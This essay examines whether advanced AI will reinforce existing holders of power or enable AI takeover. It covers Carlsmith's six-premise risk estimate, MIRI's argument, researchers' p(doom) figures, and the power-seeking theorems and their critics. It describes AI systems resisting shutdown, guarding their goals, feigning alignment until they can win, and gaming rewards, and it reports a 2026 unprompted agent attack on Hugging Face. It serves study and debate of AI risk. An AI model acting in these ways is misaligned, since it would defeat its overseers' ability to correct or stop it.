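# Whether advanced AI strengthens existing power or makes AI takeover possible

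## What it means to hold power and to be a tool of it

People disagree about who will make society's important decisions as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take on more of its work. Some hold the reinforcement view, which expects incumbents (the governments, companies and other bodies that hold power now) to stay in charge and use AI as another means of getting their way. Others expect a small group of people to use AI to gain control over nearly everyone else. Still others think AI systems themselves could end up in control, against the wishes of the people who built them.

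The phrase "AI and power" covers two separate questions, who makes decisions and by what means they are carried out. When a tax office replaces its inspectors with software, the means change, but the same ministry may go on setting the same taxes. A coup changes who decides, and it can leave the government's offices and computers as they were. Evidence about means is fairly easy to find, because anyone can see a police force buy a facial recognition system, but it doesn't show who will command the police in twenty years.

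### Two senses of power

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) proposed one of the best-known definitions in political science: a person has power over others to the extent that he or she can make them do what they would not have done anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do keep to the right, but would have done so without the command, so it shows no power. A policeman who makes traffic turn at a junction where most cars go straight does have power over the drivers.

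Dahl measured this amount of power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that someone does a thing if the powerful person acts, and p2 is the probability that they do it if the powerful person does not act. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from the teacher leaves that chance unchanged, M is zero. If a threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, M is 0.98. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, says that these equations never proved useful. Dahl himself saw no valid way to compare a teacher's power over ten students with a police department's power over a city's parked cars, but the comparison with what would have happened anyway survives these objections.

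Writers on AI takeover usually define power differently from Dahl. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, uses a working definition from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the main arguments that AI could take power from people. On this definition, power is whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal, such as money, energy and computing technology. Philosophers call this power-to, and they call Dahl's kind power-over.

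One person's gain in power-to need not be another's loss. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and patients gain too. Bales uses the distinction between power-to and power over others to show that people will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain it. The claim that AI systems will gain power is about resources, while the claim that more power for one party means less for another is about control over others, so the conclusion does not follow from them. It may still be true, but the argument needs a further premise, such as that AI systems will take resources people need or use their own resources to control people.

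Power can be defined as the ability to bring about what one wants, including by getting others to do what they otherwise would not.

### Holders and instruments

Dahl separated power from the things that support it, which he called its base. A US president's base of power over a senator includes patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. The base has no effect until the president uses it, for example by promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. Dahl called these acts the means or instruments of power. In arguments about AI, "instrument" also covers the thing used. An instrument of power in this wider sense is something that a holder of power uses to get its way and that does not itself decide. Rifles and spreadsheets are instruments, and so are private soldiers until they refuse an order.

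The holder of power is the person, group or system whose decision would stand if others tried to reverse it. Who Rules America?'s *studying power* records that Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power as the chance to realise one's own will even when others resist. We can test who holds power over a particular decision by asking whether someone with a reason to undo it could do so. Nobody has to try, since a dictator whom no one dares to oppose still holds power. Bales likewise uses a notion of power-over that requires only the ability to control people, whether or not anyone uses it.

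The reversal test is about practice more than law. A parliament may have the right to repeal a decree, but if its members would go to prison for voting that way, the decree stands. The answer can also vary by issue. A central bank may prevail over a finance minister on interest rates but have no say over the army.

Dahl wanted claims about who rules to be tested against this kind of evidence. In 1958 he complained that C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, two prominent scholars of American elites, had not tested their main hypothesis on a range of specific cases. Domhoff thinks this complaint replaced the real issues with a quarrel about method. Dahl's test is hard to apply to AI because most of the decisions in dispute have not been made yet.

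Dahl also confined power to relations among people, so his definition must be extended before anyone can ask whether an AI system holds power. The reversal test is easier to extend, because it does not depend on what the holder is made of or whether it has feelings. But it must also require that the holder make decisions. Otherwise, a runaway train that nobody can stop would count as holding power. Deciding means at least choosing among options for the sake of some result, and choosing differently when others get in the way.

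### Four possible outcomes

For a whole society, the test has four possible answers:

- Incumbents keep power and have better tools. Their decisions stand as before, perhaps more firmly, and AI is an instrument.
- A new group of people gains power. AI is still an instrument, in different hands. If the group is very small and controls nearly everyone else, the result is extreme power concentration.
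- AI systems gain power. If they gain control over humanity's future against the will of people, who cannot win it back, this is AI takeover.
- No one effectively steers. People and AI systems make countless decisions, events follow from the way these interact, and nobody who objects can change the course. Bales mentions a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or shape.

A society could go through several of these outcomes in turn. Those who hold power now might keep it for a decade and then lose it to their own generals or AI systems.

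Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer what happens to them, whether or not anyone set out to take it. When this happens through many small handovers to AI, without a seizure of power, it is usually called gradual disempowerment. Bales distinguishes three forms of loss. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you, so a basketball coach who directs a willing team for the team's own good does not dominate it. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and other people in it. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species no longer has influence over the direction of civilisation.

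Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, or the reverse. Bales imagines the first case, in which AI systems run the rest of the galaxy and leave people to flourish on Earth. The second could occur under a worldwide human dictator. Almost everyone would live under domination, but humanity would not count as disenfranchised because a human would still be making the decisions. People who fear AI systems and people who fear billionaires are likely to disagree about whether that makes the dictator the lesser evil.

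### Three hard cases

A ruler who always follows an AI system's advice, and cannot check its reasoning, may still be able to overrule or dismiss the system. If the ministers would obey the ruler when the ruler rejects the advice, and the system could not prevent it, then the ruler holds power, even if this rarely happens. A child king whose regent governs for him is in a different position. The decrees carry the king's name, but the regent's choices stand because the child can neither overrule nor dismiss him.

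Dahl described a similar case. The president of a company announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of them beforehand. Dahl treated the order of events as a clue to who runs the company, but it doesn't settle the question. The head of sales has power over the president if the president would otherwise have chosen differently. To tell who holds the power, though, one has to know what happens when the president says no. The head of sales may also just be good at guessing what the president wants to hear. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues estimated the influence of 34 US senators from their recorded votes. A senator who took no position in advance and then voted with the expected winners would look influential, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. An AI adviser could likewise look influential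 by proposing what the person it advises already wants, especially if its developers had trained it to please.

A ruler who relies on an AI adviser may become less able to do without it over time, whereas a child king grows up and can take over from the regent. Once the ministries have let their own experts go, a ruler who rejects the AI's advice may have no workable policy. The ruler then keeps the right to reverse decisions but loses the ability, and can fairly be compared to a child king. But if the company that trains the AI can change its advice at will, the company is the regent, not the AI.

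Suppose an army's software produces its target lists and an officer must approve each target. If the officer can strike a name off the list and it stays off, the software is an instrument. But an officer who has only a few seconds for each name and can't see the evidence behind it has little basis for refusing, so it may be fair to conclude that nobody really decided on a single strike. It is clearer that the high command controls the war as a whole, because it can switch the software off, change the threshold at which it lists a person, or order a ceasefire. Junior officers have lost discretion, and the people who set the thresholds have gained it. The software may get the wrong people killed, which is a terrible fault, but it is still an instrument because its owners can overrule it.

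The last case is a company head who alone commands a very large AI workforce. Human employees can refuse orders. Engineers resign, accountants talk to the authorities, and guards decline to use force. An AI workforce that obeys one person removes this internal check, so the test is whether the board, the courts or the government can still stop the company head. If a court can order the data centres shut and they do shut, the company head is rich and has powerful tools but is still subject to the law. If no court or government could enforce such an order, the case is one of power concentration, and it would become extreme if the head's control reached nearly everyone. All of this assumes that the AI workforce obeys. If it ignores orders to stop from everyone, including its owner, then the owner had less power than it seemed, and the case is on its way to an AI takeover.

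### Misalignment, risk and the dispute of September 2026

An AI workforce that ignored its owner would be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial or grave. An AI system that faithfully helps its user become a dictator is not misaligned with that user. Catastrophic risk and existential risk instead concern the size of the harm. A catastrophe is very large-scale harm from which humanity may still recover. Existential risk, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, includes human extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for a desirable future. Deaths, even in great numbers, and a permanent loss of power can therefore each occur without the other.

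In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe, but it would be an AI takeover only if the swarm went on to control humanity's future and people could not regain control.

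Amodei's essay was part of a quarrel that brought these questions to a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI on 12 September. Two days later President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking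 over the world as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In terms of the reversal test, he was claiming that his own decision would stand. Other critics thought the public was afraid of the wrong thing. Ball (2026) made this complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expected a very powerful AI to value humanity's existence, and worried more about people using AI to kill and oppress one another. The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, also told readers to worry about the humans behind the bots. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, described AI as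 a new tool of the super-rich, but added that a superintelligence, if anyone managed to build one, would probably care no more about people than people care about ants.

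## The argument that AI systems could take power from people

The best-known argument for expecting AI takeover, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied them, partly so that readers who disagreed could say which number they would change. He wrote it while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and he warned that he and the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

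Carlsmith began by distinguishing an accident from an adversary. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. An AI system that makes plans might do both if people stood in the way of its objective. Some writers compare our position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

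### The six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith asked whether all of the following would come true by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people (65%).
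2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
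6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The first five premises together describe AI takeover, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be.

Most of the doubt is about premises 3 and 5. Premise 3 concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. Carlsmith nevertheless thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. A system could hide its faults by pretending to be better aligned than it is, though he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and expected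 developers to be looking for it. Companies might also release a system they had doubts about because a rival was about to release one.

Premise 5 is uncertain because $1 trillion in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first as warnings, and he thought the world might then correct the problem. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and he noted that a misaligned system could behave well for years after its release if open defiance was still too risky.

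Carlsmith gave premise 6 the least thought. Some people hope that highly intelligent systems would converge on good aims, in which case losing power to them might not be so bad. He doubted this. He accepted that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly.

He called the total unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

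### Which premises events have settled

Carlsmith's figures are one careful person's estimates from 2021. Events since then have settled premise 2, because the leading companies are competing to build AI agents that plan and act on their own. They have also mostly settled premise 1, which requires superhuman performance at only some of the tasks that bring power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The open questions in premise 1 are how well such systems plan over long periods and how accurately they judge what power would bring them.

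If premises 1 and 2 are certain and the other numbers stay the same, the product rises from 5% to about 10%. But the other numbers should probably change too. Carlsmith put premise 3 at only 40% partly because researchers might have fifty years to make progress on alignment, and capable systems arrived within about five. However, researchers can now study real systems of roughly the kind he had in mind, which he expected to help.

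Premises 3 to 6 are still in dispute. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that deployed systems can do serious harm that nobody asked for. The damage was far below the trillion-dollar mark, and an attack is not necessarily a bid for power. But it looks like one of the warnings Carlsmith expected, so the response to it bears on premises 4 and 5.

### Does multiplying the premises make the answer too low?

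Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, blamed part of the error on the method. If someone splits a claim into n steps and, wanting to seem reasonably uncertain, gives each step a probability of about one half, the product will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject is. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Critics call this mistake the multiple stage fallacy.

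Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier steps as given, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose there is an even chance that society will handle AI badly. Each of four dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. The chance that all four happen is actually about 33%. Once the first step has happened, society is probably handling AI badly, so the second has an 82% chance and the later ones close to 90%.

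The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looked for such links in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave his premises. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 13 had a positive correlation, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. The post warns readers to put almost no trust in this statistic. It also measures only opinions, which can be correlated even if the events are not.

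In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith agreed that a common cause, such as general incompetence or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, could link the premises. But he pointed out that some claims have several parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the case for catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail to cope. His report includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This result is weak support for the original estimate, because by then he was used to thinking about the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

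Soares's own estimates are a better guide to how much splitting the argument matters. In the three-premise version, he gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six-premise version came to 69%. Splitting the argument further therefore lowered his result by about 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differed by more than 70. Most of their disagreement is about AI and society rather than the number of premises.

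Soares also objected that Carlsmith required many things to go wrong for a catastrophe but only one to go right for survival, when one could as easily require many things to go right. He gave an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if not all three conditions held, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He accepted that catastrophe could also happen in ways his six premises did not cover, and in the report he suggested adding a percentage point or two for them.

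The two men differed most clearly over warnings. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a useful warning might never come. If one did, he expected people to fail to learn from it, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic, which had not led to a ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed out that the public had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island.

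### The case that takeover is the expected result

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made the stronger case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, is that if any group builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The claim gives no date for superintelligence and would not apply to one built by a much better understood method.

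MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement from the same year, argues for the same conclusion. It relies on much the same premises as Carlsmith but treats nearly all of them as close to certain.

On premise 1, MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at human ability. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. On premise 2, MIRI points out that companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals, and argues that they could hardly avoid it, because a system that completes long projects in a changing world has to keep finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish switches to another plan when its opponent blocks one, without having any feelings about the opponent. For a system acting in the world, people who try to switch it off or change its goal are obstacles too. This is a form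 of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would all find power useful and so seek it.

MIRI is confident in premise 3 for two main reasons. The first is that training selects for behaviour and doesn't install a chosen goal. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but people ended up liking sweet and fatty food, and they invented contraception. The second is that nobody can safely test how an AI would act once it could take power. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, and a superintelligence would likewise have reason to behave well until it could win. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Soares added that this could go wrong even if alignment is not extraordinarily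 difficult, as long as it takes longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one.

Premises 4 and 5 then nearly merge, because a system able to do enormous damage would soon be able to win. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so get through almost two hundred years of thought in a week. MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down, but still expects superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all rivals combined. Premise 6 hardly needs arguing on this view, since the result is extinction. People would die because the system had other uses for the planet, much as builders clear the weeds from a construction site. The book includes a story in which an AI releases a virus that causes cancers, so that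 people will turn to the AI for cures. The authors take pains to say that they are not predicting this particular scenario, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively. Much of the gap between this estimate and Carlsmith's comes from disagreement over whether people can learn anything about strong AI systems from weak ones. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith said he expected developers to use systems in limited settings, find out what goes wrong, and take back control where necessary, rather than press a "big red deploy button" once and hope for the best.

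If MIRI is right that a system might behave well only until it can win, then good behaviour by today's systems is little evidence of safety. This makes the argument hard to test, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, made that complaint in the title of their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). A prediction that is hard to test can still be true, but the difficulty is a reason to be unsure and does not by itself justify a probability of 90%. To reach that figure, MIRI also needs the claims that training rarely produces the intended goals and that a superintelligence would win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) likewise treats the matter as open.

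### The odds that individual researchers give

Many researchers give a single probability of disaster, known in the field as p(doom), without assigning numbers to separate premises. In September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. He added that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio, and that his worry was superintelligence, which AI might help to build. Axios also reported estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and of up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The New York Times' *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's first meeting with its reporter, at which he put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%.

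These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Carlsmith's ran to 2070 and included a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes. Some estimates of doom also include people using AI to make weapons, which is not AI takeover. One person's figures can also vary with the purpose. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments 10% over 20 years, and also that he really thinks the risk is above 50%.

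Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, Axios reported. He considers mass death a possible result, saying that "if that happens then most people could die".

Nobody has a scientific method for working out the odds that AI systems will take power from people. The estimates people give are evidence that many who know the technology well are seriously worried, but they can't establish which premise is right.

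### What different sceptics reject

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith (2021) published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives his numbers and those of four reviewers whose totals were lower. The last column shows each total recalculated assuming premises 1 and 2 are certain.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total | Total if 1 and 2 are certain |
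|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | 21% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace, a philosopher, looked like a sceptic in 2021 mainly because he doubted that such systems would exist by 2070. Without that doubt, his other estimates imply twice the risk that Carlsmith's do. The reviewers might answer differently today, but the comparison shows that AI progress has weakened one reason for scepticism and barely affected others.

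Garfinkel's main doubts were about motive, the subject of premises 3 and 4. He thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power, and he was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it. Thorstad, also a philosopher, wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and gave premise 3 a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. People who take this position deny that AI would use its capabilities to take control, though they can accept that it will become far more capable than humans.

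Others doubt premise 5, that AI systems could win. Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to correct misaligned systems fairly easily, because there would be many competing actors, better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. He made exceptions for a sudden leap in capabilities and for long-term deception by all the AI systems. Ben Levinstein, whose total was 12%, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages people have besides intelligence. Thorstad also doubted the premise and gave it a probability of 0.5%.

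A third group objects to treating AI as a party to the contest at all. Hiltzik, who told readers to worry about the humans behind the bots, is close to this view. In terms of Carlsmith's premises, these sceptics deny that the important systems will be planners with objectives of their own. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised programs might handle most tasks, and people do not fear that a program such as an image classifier will seize power. That doubt is harder to hold now that companies sell agents, but an agent that carries out plans for its owner may still be only an instrument. MIRI says that "the ASI has you", meaning that a superintelligence would control whoever built it and so could not be an instrument.

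Someone who rejects AI takeover for this third reason still has reason to worry about power. Carlsmith's estimate excludes all cases in which AI helps the wrong people gain control, so even an estimate of zero would not be evidence against extreme power concentration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger that successful alignment would not remove. The two dangers may also be linked. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers, an academic computer scientist, put the risk from misaligned AI below 0.001% but complained that Carlsmith's framing neglected how catastrophes from misalignment and human misuse might be connected.

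## Would AI systems seek power?

An AI system might be able to take power but never try. Several of Carlsmith's reviewers doubted that AI systems would seek power more than they doubted that AI systems could take it. The usual argument that they would seek it is instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. If that claim holds, people could predict that an AI system will seek power without knowing its goal.

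### From a chess robot to a general claim

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk about the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

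A chess-playing robot can't play once someone switches it off. That is a very bad outcome by its own measure, so it will try to prevent it if it can foresee it. More computers and energy would help it play, so it will try to get those too, if necessary by breaking into other machines. Omohundro said it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot doesn't need to be given a wish to live, because its resistance follows from its chess goal, its ability to plan, and the lack of any other goal that would count against resisting.

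Omohundro thought such a system would also protect its goal. An agent that loves books, for example, has a reason to stop anyone from changing it into one that burns them, because its future actions would then undo what it is working for now. He allowed for exceptions. An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and telling its opponent, because its threats would then be credible.

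The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some things make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat all five as forms of power. Bostrom also held that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If both claims are true, a highly intelligent system need not have kind goals, and most other goals would still give it a reason to gain power.

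Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Most later criticism is about that inference.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, in which the agent is off for good. The right door leads to three other end states, and the agent can pick any of them. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can treat each of the four end states as equally likely to be the one it ranks first. The left door is best only if the agent ranks being off first, so the right door is best with probability 3/4. With 99 end states behind the right door, the probability would be 99%. The right door is more likely to be best because it leads to more end states, and the calculation doesn't assume that the agent dislikes being off.

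*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general result of this kind. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and receives a numerical reward in each. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which lists the reward for every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat.

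They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or settle in one neighbouring state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. This measures power-to, and the model doesn't need to include anyone for the agent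 to have power over.

Roughly, the theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set plus something extra. The larger set is then optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues defined "most" by taking any reward function and counting all the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose a designer wants the agent choosing between the two doors to accept shutdown, and gives it 10 points for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the other end states. That agent goes left. But 18 of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers put the 10 behind the right door. So the result holds even when the starting goal favours shutdown.

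The paper applies this to a moment in Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. Most reward functions make it best to go another way, although very few of them resemble the game's real scoring. The same mathematics implies that a robot will usually not stay forever in any given spot in a room. Unlike an ordinary spot, shutdown is a state the robot can't leave, so the robot has to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

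The proof assumes finitely many states and an agent that can see which state it is in and acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way make no difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks rarely meet these conditions, and that designers try to choose a good reward function. They only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others.

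*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumptions that the agent acts optimally and sees everything. It shows that similar tendencies appear whenever a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as its reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Turner nevertheless came to think that optimal policies were a misleading model for AI safety. A system trained with rewards does not necessarily end up with reward as its goal.

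### How far would an agent go?

David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's sceptical reviewers, criticised these results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that people use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. One is that power would help agents reach many goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue power. An argument for AI takeover needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

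He finds little in Turner's theorem to support the stronger claim. A system trying to take control of the world would have good reason to resist shutdown, but this doesn't show that any system would try to take control. An agent whose goal is to save the whales can also want to be in a better position to achieve it.

Thorstad also shows that counting states can give strange results. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does something like counting sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two doors, replacing the one off state with ten slightly different ones would raise the probability that the left door is best from 1/4 to 10/13, or about 77%. If real agents would behave like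 this, engineers could easily make them accept something very like shutdown. But if a sensible agent would see that the ten states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the original result.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. An agent that assigns a value of 10 to being off acts on that value, whatever it would have done with different values. The 18 shuffles that favour the right door matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. It isn't just luck that he is not a criminal, even though most shuffles of his values would make him one, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

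Thorstad is right that the theorem describes agents with random goals and that training is not random. But whether a trained agent seeks power then depends on how closely training controls its goals, and simple systems often learn the wrong ones. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall.

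Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems learn from wider experience. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the objection, but weaker evidence of what a model would do during a task, since a system can describe the right action and then take a different one.

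### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, but argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Suppose the superintelligence's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or gather resources would delay the milk. Similarly, a billion dollars would help Gallow with his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

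Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is as likely to favour one as the other. But across larger sets of choices, he finds that such an agent is more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later.

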